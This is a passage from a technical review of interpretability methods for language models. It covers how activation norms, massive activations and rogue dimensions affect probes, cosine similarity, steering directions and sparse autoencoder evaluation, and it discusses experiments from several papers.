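In the example above, the write turns the activation by 53 degrees. The cosine of that angle is 0.6, which is also the factor that multiplies the logits. The two are equal because the final normalisation discards the norm, so the output can depend only on how far the activation points into the ignored subspace.

A probe trained on unit-length activations could therefore still detect an entropy neuron's effect. In the example, 0.8 of the unit vector's length lies in the ignored subspace. Direct logit attribution is much more likely to miss the neuron. This common method multiplies a component's write by the output matrix while keeping the normalisation divisor fixed, so it attributes almost no effect to entropy neurons.

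*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the same kind of error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Direct logit attribution differed from the true direct effect by an average of 49 per cent of that effect's size.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

That paper also provides a good check on the mechanism. It removed LayerNorm from four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing each token's divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, while fine-tuning the model. If entropy neurons work only through the divisor, they should stop working once the divisor is constant.

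The same three entropy neurons stood out in the original GPT-2 Medium, in a version fine-tuned with LayerNorm and in the version without it. Replacing any of them with its average raised the loss in the original, raised it less in the version fine-tuned with LayerNorm and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning alone had therefore already weakened the neurons' effect. The model without LayerNorm uses a fixed divisor, so its neurons cannot affect the loss through the proposed route of changing the divisor. Because replacing them had no effect in that model, they had no other important way of affecting the loss.

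The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, with an average prediction entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019 but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Disabled entropy neurons probably explain only part of this. Without normalisation, every block receives inputs of varying size, and the fine-tuning also penalised differences in norm between tokens. The first token's norm, which reached about 3,600 in the original, stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55 to 45 per cent, so most sinks did not depend on that large norm.

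### Onion representations

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a different use of magnitude in gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single vector, its state, as memory. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order, so the state had to hold the whole sequence by the end of the input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 coordinates all learned the task. Those of the smallest size got 95 per cent of sequences exactly right, and the others got 97 to 100 per cent.

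The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the network's state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's state into another's and checked whether the network repeated the resulting mixed sequence. It did so only in the largest networks. They next hypothesised that each subspace holds a pair of neighbouring tokens, which explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

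A clue came from the gates, which control how much of each new input enters the state. In the largest network, different coordinates closed sharply at different positions. In a network with 64 coordinates, all the gates closed gradually together, so later tokens entered at smaller and smaller scales. The third hypothesis was therefore that the scale of a token's vector marks its position. To replace the token at position j, the researchers changed the state to

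h_new = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

Here e_old and e_new are learned vectors for the two tokens, and s_j is the scale for position j. The parameters g, γ, β and b are also learned. The table shows the percentage of edits of each kind that produced the intended sequence.

| Hypothesis behind the edit | 48 coordinates | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
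| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| One scale per position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Csordás and colleagues call the third kind of code an onion representation, because the network reads it by peeling off layers. They built a simplified version in which the state after reading is

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃ + …

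The network outputs x₁, the token with the largest scale. It then receives that token as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves x₂ with the largest scale. The scheme works because the later scales add up to at most 0.67, less than the first token's scale of 1. None of the five trained copies of this simplified network made errors.

No single direction separates the positions in such a state, because a direction that detects a given token responds to it at every position, only with different strengths. In the GRUs with 64 coordinates, a linear probe that tried to read the whole sequence at once was right 1 per cent of the time, and a small neural network was right 4 per cent of the time. A probe that read and removed one token at a time reached 97 per cent.

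The linear methods do work in some networks this small, so size alone does not explain these failures. The researchers also trained GRUs with the same 64 coordinates that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so couldn't peel off tokens this way. In those networks, a linear probe reached 89 per cent and the edits to neighbouring pairs reached 95 per cent. The onion code therefore depends on the feedback as well as on the small size. Size matters because there are 270 combinations of token and position, but 64 coordinates allow only 64 directions at right angles to one another. The onion code needs only 30 token directions.

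The evidence that small GRUs use this code is strong, but it comes as much from the failure of the linear edits as from the success of the onion edit. The onion edit also worked in the largest networks, even though they have a separate subspace for each position. It can reproduce the effect of their gates because s_j has a separate decay rate for each coordinate.

This flexibility also means that a token's direction can change with its position. If two coordinates are multiplied by 0.4 and 0.6 at each step, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.16, 0.36) after two steps, a rotation of 21 degrees. The code does not depend on the norm of the whole state h, since dividing h by ‖h‖ preserves the ratios between the layers and the sequence can still be recovered.

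### Onion codes beyond small recurrent networks

Nobody seems to have demonstrated an onion representation in a large transformer. Csordás and colleagues suspected that one might exist, because language models also have to fit many features into relatively few coordinates, but they didn't test any transformers. A transformer has less need for this code because it can use attention to look back at earlier tokens instead of storing them all in one vector.

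The closest later results are mostly negative. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined attention heads whose output depends on a token's position in the text. As position increased, the outputs moved along a smooth curve in two dimensions, so position was encoded in their coordinates rather than their magnitude. The correlation between output size and position was at most 0.31 in absolute value, although such a head could easily encode distance from the start of the text in the size of its output.

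*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tested the onion hypothesis on sequences of phonemes, the sounds that make up words. As the hypothesis predicts, the norm of a phoneme's contribution was largest at the first position and then fell, but its direction also changed with position. The paper compared the onion edit, which only shrinks the vector, with a "spiral" edit that also rotates it. The spiral edit did about as well at the first few positions and much better from the fourth on, so magnitude is only part of how these networks encode position.

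### Norm and hallucination

A signal in the overall norm would be more useful in practice if, for example, a language model's activations became shorter when it made something up. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small using 15 prompts of each of three types. Some gave almost no context ("It is"), some were ambiguous ("The bank announced record levels of"), and some combined technical terms that the model had almost certainly never seen together ("The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene"). The model continued each prompt for up to 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

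The unfamiliar prompts had the lowest average norm in 19 of the 20 runs. Their norm averaged 237.3 across all runs, compared with 245.8 for the prompts with little context and 243.6 for the ambiguous ones. But the difference from the prompts with little context was significant in only 4 of the 20 runs before correction for multiple comparisons, and in 2 after. The median effect size of −0.28 means that an unfamiliar prompt had a lower norm than a prompt with little context about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

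The consistency across 19 of 20 runs is limited evidence because each run generated new text from the same 45 prompts. It shows that these particular prompts differ, but not that other unfamiliar prompts would. Korun similarly notes that tokens from the same continuation resemble each other, so treating all 900 tokens of one type as independent made significant results 4 to 16 times as common. The experiment also tests for hallucination only indirectly, since it compares types of prompt rather than true and false statements.

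Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, repeated the test with 15 more prompts of each type. The unfamiliar prompts still had the lowest average norm, at 238.0, but the median effect sizes shrank to −0.21 and −0.16. Each comparison was significant after correction in 4 of 20 runs. Half the prompts were the same as before, so this isn't an independent replication. Results from the smaller set may be unreliable, since a different measure separated the types in 90 per cent of runs with 15 prompts per type but in only 5 per cent with 30.

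It is also unclear whether these norms reflect the activations' original magnitude. Korun used the last entry in the software's list of hidden states by layer. In the widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2, that entry appears to come after the final LayerNorm. If so, LayerNorm had already removed the original norm, and the remaining differences in norm came from its learned gains and bias acting on activations with different directions.

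The input embeddings showed the opposite pattern. Tokens generated from unfamiliar prompts had longer embeddings (3.22 compared with 3.11), and the difference from ambiguous prompts was significant in 18 of 20 runs. A token has the same input embedding wherever it occurs, so the difference reflects the rarer words in the text rather than the model's uncertainty about it.

### Norm and uncertainty in reasoning

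*The Tell-Tale Norm* finds a stronger relationship in larger models, where longer activations go with greater uncertainty. In the last quarter of the layers, the rank correlation between the norm and next-token entropy was 0.52 in Llama 3 8B and 0.63 to 0.67 in three Qwen3 models. This doesn't directly contradict the GPT-2 results, because a model can be unsure of the next word on a familiar topic and confident about it on an unfamiliar one. But it means a low norm isn't a general sign of uncertainty.

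The paper suggests that critical tokens need a sharper separation between logits, which requires longer activations. However, the final normalisation removes any uniform increase in length before the model computes its logits. A sharper separation would also lower the entropy, whereas the paper finds that entropy rises with the norm. Entropy neurons would produce that pattern, since they raise both the norm and the entropy, but they wouldn't explain larger norms in layers before the last.

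The paper also reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between the norm and the strength of sparse-autoencoder features linked to reasoning. These are correlations across all layers, and both quantities rise steeply near the end of the model, so growth with depth could account for much of the agreement. A theorem in the paper connects the two more formally, through the approximation

‖h‖² ≈ z₁² + z₂² + …

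where the z_i are the feature strengths. This holds if the features are nearly orthogonal and rebuild the activation well. But any additional feature then raises the norm, whether or not it has to do with reasoning. The link to reasoning in particular comes from the theorem's assumptions about how activations differ when a model reasons.

The paper's intervention multiplied high-norm activations in the last quarter of the layers by 0.1. In Qwen3 14B, this reduced accuracy on reasoning problems much more than scaling an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The scaling has the same effect as making every later write at those tokens ten times larger, so it disrupts computation there. The result shows that high-norm tokens matter more to the answer than average ones, which is plausible for words such as "if" and "but". This doesn't establish that the model uses the norm itself, and a better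 control would be equally important tokens with ordinary norms.

Researchers can use the norm even if the model doesn't. *The Tell-Tale Norm* uses it to decide where to run a layer again, when to add an earlier high-norm activation to the current one, and which of several answers to choose. Together, these methods produced an average relative improvement of 4.5 per cent, and 9.1 per cent on harder problems. The second method also changes the activation's direction, so its gains can't be attributed to magnitude alone.

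The method for choosing answers adds up the norms over all tokens and roughly the last two-thirds of the layers, so it favours long answers. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 90 scores 1.8 times as high as one of 500 tokens with an average norm of 100. Choosing the longest answer would be a simple baseline, and using the average norm per token would remove the advantage of length.

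## Comparing activations and training probes

A few large coordinates can determine both how similar activations look and what a probe learns from them. Dividing by the norm doesn't prevent this, because a coordinate that dominates a vector's length also dominates its direction.

### Which coordinates determine cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁/(‖u‖‖v‖) + … + u_d v_d/(‖u‖‖v‖)

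Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, calculated each coordinate's average contribution to the cosine similarity between two tokens' activations, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens. These averages add up to the mean cosine similarity, a common measure of anisotropy, the tendency of activations to point in similar directions. If all 768 coordinates of their models contributed equally, each would supply 0.13 per cent of the total, but in the later layers one coordinate often supplied most of it. They call such coordinates rogue dimensions.

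They then removed the coordinates that contributed most, recalculated the cosines and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²). They compared the results with those from word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
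| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate almost entirely determined the cosine similarity between token representations. Such dominant coordinates, called rogue dimensions, responded mainly to full stops and the first position, as massive activations do. But zeroing them in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, so cosine similarity there mostly reflected dimensions the model hardly used.

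Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity and found that standardising improved the agreement in all layers except BERT's early ones. The late layers had seemed to lose word meaning, but once standardised, they matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied a lot. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often less than standardising.

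### When to use ranks instead of cosine

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on sentence embeddings from 19 models. The best predictor of whether another measure would beat cosine was the share of total variance in the most variable coordinate. In GPT-2 this share was 41 per cent.

In the ten models with a share below 1 per cent, the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in rank correlation with the similarity labels. In the other nine, cosine averaged 0.324, and comparing ranks added 0.053. Scaling every embedding to length one first barely changed these gains, so differences in length didn't cause them.

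Removing the ten principal components with the most variance raised cosine's score from 0.324 to 0.417 in those nine models. The best alternative measure reached only about 0.379 on the original embeddings, so removing the components helped more than changing the measure. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In the ten models with evenly spread variance, removing the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those components carried useful information. The variance share is therefore worth measuring before removing any components.

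### Which tokens to read

A probe that classifies whole texts has to reduce many activations to one vector or one score. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes to detect answers that make claims their source documents don't support. The probes used activations from a separate language model that processed the documents, question and answer. These activations were averaged over the answer's tokens only, because the document tokens have the same activations whether or not the answer is faithful.

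AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Across four models, averaging gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 in cross-validation. Reading only the second-to-last token of the answer gave 0.63 to 0.70, and reading the last token before the answer gave about 0.52.

An unsupported claim can appear anywhere in an answer, which favours averaging activations over all the answer's tokens. For other properties, the last token may be enough. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the last token's activation separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than taking the maximum over tokens. Reading only the last token misses any information the model hasn't carried forward to it, while averaging discards word order and weakens a signal that is present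 at only a few tokens.

### How to pool them

For a linear probe, averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual tokens, because

w·(h₁ + … + h_N)/N = (w·h₁ + … + w·h_N)/N

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages token scores, which shows which tokens raised the result. It compares this with attention pooling, a weighted average in which each token's weight depends on its dot product with a learned query. Attention pooling can focus on the few tokens that matter, but it can also put nearly all its weight on a token with a massive activation.

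*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes covariance pooling, which projects the activations to a few dimensions and averages the products of pairs of coordinates. This captures which coordinates rise and fall together, information that an ordinary average discards. But it also squares large values, so a value of 1,000 contributes 1,000,000 before averaging unless the projection excludes that coordinate.

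### How pooling can reveal text length

Averaging activations over a text's tokens can reveal the text's length. Suppose the first token always has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and the other tokens' values there average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The first token then contributes 1,000/20 = 50 to the mean of a 20-token text, but 1,000/21 ≈ 47.6 if the text is one token longer. The other tokens typically shift the mean by only about 0.2, so this coordinate reveals the length almost exactly. If true answers in the training data tend to be longer than false ones, a probe can score well by using length alone.

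Leaving out the first token, and any others with massive activations, before averaging removes this source of information about length. Dividing the pooled vector by its norm doesn't remove it. If the rest of the mean has norm 20 in both texts, the coordinate becomes 0.93 in the shorter text and 0.78 in the longer one. Standardising doesn't remove it either, because it only rescales the coordinate. Dividing each token's activation vector by its own norm before averaging would limit the first token's contribution to 1/N, which still depends on length.

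Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a related problem without any massive activation. Their probes judged a claim from the difference between its activations when followed by "Yes" and when followed by "No". Since a token can attend only to earlier ones, the two versions have identical activations up to the last token. Averaging each version over its L tokens and subtracting therefore gives

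(h_Yes − h_No)/L

The probe's input is the last-token difference divided by the text's length. The median length was under 20 tokens in one dataset and nearly 200 in another, so a probe trained on the first received inputs about ten times smaller on the second. Here only the magnitude depends on length, so dividing the difference by its norm would remove the effect.

Switching to the last token raised AUROC by 0.022 for probes based on class means and left it unchanged for logistic regression. On the dataset with the shortest claims, the share of claims that the class-mean probes called true fell from 66 to 55 per cent. An unusual rate of positive answers was one of the few visible signs of a problem.

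Several checks can expose a probe that reads length:

- **Length-only baseline.** In Rathmayr and colleagues' data, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.664 overall. It reached 0.712 on question answering but was close to chance on the other two tasks.
- **Comparison at similar lengths.** When Rathmayr and colleagues compared answers only within tenths of the length distribution, their best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so it relied on length very little.
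- **Padding.** Adding neutral text to an example shouldn't move its score much. A shift proportional to 1/N points to dilution of a large value.
- **Shuffled labels.** *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into a run without one. Early activations succeeded more often, so a probe could have relied on position. Probes trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position averaged 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.84 for the real labels.

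These checks are still necessary when reading the last token. *LARFT* (2026) reports that the last token of a generated text encodes the text's length from layer 2 onwards.

### Centring, standardising, whitening and dividing by the norm

These steps discard different information. In the table, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix.

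| Step | Result | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | h − μ | The average activation |
| Standardising | (h − μ)/σ, coordinate by coordinate | The average and the scale of each coordinate |
| Whitening | Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ) | The average, all scales and all correlations between coordinates |
| Dividing by the norm | h/‖h‖ | The length of each activation |

The first three apply one reversible transformation to every activation, provided that no direction has zero variance. A linear probe with an intercept can therefore make exactly the same decisions before and after them. They matter because they change cosines, the ease of training and the effect of a penalty on weights. Dividing by the norm applies a different factor to each activation, and the lost length can't be recovered afterwards. (The three-probe test described earlier measures the cost.)

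Centring activations on one overall mean may not be enough. When Gorbett and colleagues tested one unsupervised method, the difference in activations between "Yes" and "No" was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between claims. A probe could satisfy the training objective just by detecting the word, so they centred the "Yes" and "No" versions of the claims separately.

Standardising activations can make a failing probe work. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* trained linear probes to predict the next token from each layer. In layers 8 to 28 of a model with massive activations, the probes did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, while probes on a gated model with smaller activations did much better. After standardising, the two models had comparable results. The raw activations already contained the information, but a few huge coordinates had made the probe hard to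 train.

A few tokens with extreme values can also inflate σ. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is about 32. Dividing by 32 nearly erases the ordinary variation in that coordinate. Researchers should therefore exclude tokens with massive activations before calculating μ and σ.

Whitening goes further and gives every direction equal variance, including directions that contain mostly noise. It also needs more examples than coordinates, because otherwise Σ has no inverse.

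### How strongly to regularise

Most probes add an L2 penalty to the training loss, which discourages large weights:

loss + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²)

This penalty favours coordinates with large values, because they need only small weights. Suppose two coordinates separate the classes equally well, but one takes the values ±100 and the other ±1. To produce a score of 2 on its own, the first coordinate needs a weight of 0.02 (0.0004 when squared) and the second a weight of 2 (4 when squared). If the probe combines them to produce the same score, the penalty is smallest when the first coordinate contributes 99.99 per cent of it. After standardising, both coordinates contribute equally.

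Probes usually need some kind of penalty. Rathmayr and colleagues had about 15,000 training examples and up to 5,120 coordinates. With the software's default penalty, their probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.79–0.85 on new data. Tuning the penalty raised the AUROC on new data to 0.89–0.90. Keeping only the top 512 principal components, which discards the directions with the least variance, worked almost as well.

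The right λ also depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per coordinate within a class was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B. On raw activations, a penalty copied from one model to the other would be far too strong or have almost no effect.

### Regularisation and interventions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why a probe can end up reading a property from directions that the model doesn't use. They analyse ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty. Along each principal component v of the activations, the probe's weight is

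w_v = cov(v, f)/(σ_v² + λ/n)

Here f is the property, σ_f is its standard deviation, cov(v, f) is its covariance with the activations' coordinate along v, σ_v² is the variance along v, and n is the number of examples. Even if v is unrelated to f, chance produces a covariance of about σ_v σ_f/√n. Without a penalty, the weight is then about σ_f/(σ_v √n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

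With 8,000 examples, σ_f = 1 and no regularization, an irrelevant direction with σ_v = 0.01 gets a typical weight of 1.1, while a direction with σ_v = 2 and a real correlation of 0.3 gets only 0.15. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the irrelevant weight to 0.00009 and the useful one to 0.11.

They tested this on birth years in Llama 2 7B. They took the activation for one person's name, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the component from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. For comparison, they trained a direction directly on the results of such interventions.

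| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after intervention | Cosine with the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.09 |
| Probe with λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 0.90 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 1 |

The unpenalised probe read the year most accurately, but intervening along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. In a toy transformer, the corresponding cosines were 0.003 and 0.88. The unpenalised probe in that transformer was still more accurate on held-out data, so ordinary validation would have picked the wrong probe.

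Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. They chose it on the same data they used to report their results, but picking the best of about a dozen candidates is unlikely to explain nearly halving the error. They tested only one language model and only probes that predict a number. They also centred the activations without standardising them. Standardising first would enlarge coordinates that barely vary, which may undo some of the penalty's protection.

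### Mapping a probe back to raw activations

The weights of a probe trained on standardised data don't apply to the model's own activations. Substituting (h − μ)/σ into the score gives the conversion:

w_raw = w/σ, b_raw = b − w_raw·μ

The division is coordinate by coordinate. The converted probe gives exactly the same scores on raw activations. Anyone who uses its direction, w_raw, to intervene should rescale it to length one after the conversion, not before.

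A displacement calculated on standardised data, such as a difference between class means, converts the other way: each coordinate is multiplied by its σ to give the change in the raw activation. Suppose σ = (100, 0.1) and both the weights and the displacement are (1, 1) in standardised coordinates. The raw weights are then (0.01, 10) and the raw displacement is (100, 0.1). Their cosine is 0.002, although the two vectors were identical before conversion.

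In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) warns that dividing by σ can produce a direction along which the activations barely vary. Removing that direction will then have little effect, whether or not the model uses the property. Jiang compares the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions and doesn't interpret the result if the ratio is below three. In a pretrained Mamba model (a type of recurrent network) fine-tuned to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, the ratio averaged 1.0. Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 0.02 per cent, but at that ratio the small drop isn't evidence either way about whether the model uses the property.

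Removing a probe's direction may not remove the property, even if the direction is sound. Jiang trained new probes after removing the original probe's direction, and in 58 of 60 runs their accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On two tasks, removing one direction reduced small models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Removing up to 100 successive probe directions reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten cases, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by at most 4 per cent. Retraining the probe after an intervention is therefore an important check, and it takes little compute.

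### Why the best probe is often a poor steering direction

A probe's weights may point in a different direction from the difference between the class means because they also cancel noise. Suppose the first coordinate is signal plus noise and the second is one tenth of the same noise. The weights (1, −10) recover the signal exactly, but the class means differ only along (1, 0), and the cosine between these two directions is about 0.1. Adding the probe's direction to an activation would mostly change the noise coordinate.

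*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared probe weights with activation patterns in 150 probes. Multiplying a probe's raw weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives its activation pattern, which describes how activations change as the probe's score rises. The median cosine between this pattern and the class-mean difference was 0.99, but between the pattern and the weights it was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also varied more when the researchers trained on different subsets of questions.

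A low cosine between two probes doesn't show that they detect different things, because they may differ only in directions along which activations hardly vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( (w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

The correlation between the two probes' scores on that data explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well truthfulness probes worked on other kinds of data, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

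Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a noise-cancelling probe and the class-mean difference Δμ:

w ∝ (Σ_W + ρI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small ρ gives the probe, and a very large ρ gives Δμ. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, detection was best when ρ was near the average within-class variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. Steering, compared at the same level of disruption to unrelated text, was best when ρ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to Δμ.

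For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with Δμ, but for sentiment it worked about as well. Some intermediate directions steered sentiment 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than Δμ, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probes and the steering tests used matching texts.

These results fit those of Emneby and colleagues. As the ridge regression penalty λ grows, a probe's weights turn towards the covariance between the activations and the property, which for two classes points along the class-mean difference Δμ. In Llama 2 7B, however, interventions became less accurate again when λ was too large, so Δμ is a sensible default for steering but not always the best direction.

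## Training and evaluating sparse autoencoders

Researchers train an SAE on activations without the labels that a probe needs, then work out what each of its directions responds to. Massive activations inflate variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, and fill the list of the SAE's most important features with directions that change from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan measured variance explained in nine language models and the reproducibility of important features in ten, and compared several corrections.

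### The training objective

An SAE converts an activation h into a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list. In the version that Delisle and Tan mainly use,

z = TopK( ReLU( W_enc(h − μ − b) + b_enc ) )

ĥ = μ + b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here μ is the average activation, and training sets the matrix W_enc and the offsets b and b_enc. Each d_j is a direction of length one, called a feature, and z_j is its strength. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The defaults are k = 64 and four features per coordinate, which gives GPT-2 a dictionary of 3,072 features. The default training set is five million activations from the model's middle layer.

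Many earlier SAEs have no fixed k. They encourage zeros by adding a penalty on the strengths:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

*Aligned Training* (2026) explains why training with this penalty must account for the length of d_j. Halving every strength and doubling every d_j leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty, and training could repeat this without limit. Designers therefore fix each d_j at length one, or multiply each strength in the penalty by ‖d_j‖. TopK avoids the problem because it limits the number of active features, not their strengths. However, leaving the strengths unlimited causes a different problem when one direction dominates the activations.

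### Variance explained with and without PC1

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the average of ‖h − μ‖². Both are squared lengths, so each splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. Let V be the total variance, w₁ the share of it along PC1, and E_PC1 and E_content the average squared errors in the two parts. Then

FVU_total = (E_PC1 + E_content)/V

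= w₁ · E_PC1/(w₁V) + (1 − w₁) · E_content/((1 − w₁)V)

= w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

"Content" is Delisle and Tan's word for everything outside PC1. Their SAEs rebuild PC1 so well that errors along it make up less than 0.3 per cent of the total error. The first term therefore almost vanishes, which leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total/(1 − w₁)

In Qwen 2.5 7B, w₁ is 0.99888 and FVU_content is 0.330, so FVU_total is about 0.00112 × 0.330 = 0.00037. The SAE explains 99.96 per cent of the variance but misses 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1. The usual score, FVU_total, understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890.

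| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU_total | FVU_content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 |

The SAE for Qwen has a total FVU 180 times lower than the SAE for Gemma 2 9B, but outside PC1 its FVU is about 1.5 times that of the Gemma SAE. Total FVU distorts comparisons less when two SAEs are trained on the same activations, because 1 − w₁ is the same for both and their ranking usually doesn't change. The distortion is worst in comparisons between models, layers or sets of tokens.

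The dictionary leaves a third of the content unexplained, but choosing the best 64 principal components for each token leaves 47 per cent unexplained in Qwen, so the unexplained third doesn't mean that training failed. Still, the 99.96 per cent figure isn't evidence that the dictionary captures nearly everything in the activations.

### Why TopK doesn't settle how to rebuild PC1

Suppose an activation has a component of 100 along PC1 and nothing else. One feature pointing exactly along PC1 rebuilds it with a strength of 100. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.2 with PC1 can also rebuild it, if their other parts cancel:

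250 · (0.2v + 0.98u) + 250 · (0.2v − 0.98u) = 100v

Here v is the PC1 direction and u is any direction perpendicular to v. The two strengths add up to 500. Both solutions have zero error and stay well within the limit of 64 features, so they score equally on the TopK objective.

The direction u is also arbitrary, and a space with thousands of dimensions offers many choices. If two training runs pick perpendicular directions for u, the cosine between their features is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many exact solutions exist when the activation consists of PC1 alone. Real activations have other components, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, but the trained dictionaries fit the pattern.

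They count a feature as shared if another run contains a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Between 44 and 68 per cent of features in a typical dictionary meet this test. Each dictionary has 38 to 106 features moderately aligned with PC1, which they call tiles, and at most 2.6 per cent of these are shared. Features with a squared cosine of at least 0.6 to PC1 recurred in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries had none.

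### Important features that don't recur

Researchers often rank features by how much the model's loss rises when they set one feature to zero in the reconstruction. In GPT-2, only 5.5 per cent of the top 50 features in this ranking recur in another run, compared with 46.6 per cent of the whole dictionary. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 recur, which fits the expectation that the highest-ranked features are the most reproducible.

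The example above explains how a tile can look so important. Removing one of the two features leaves 50v + 245u in place of 100v, an error of length 250, while removing both leaves an error of length 100. Removing just one does more damage because nothing then cancels the remaining feature's large sideways component.

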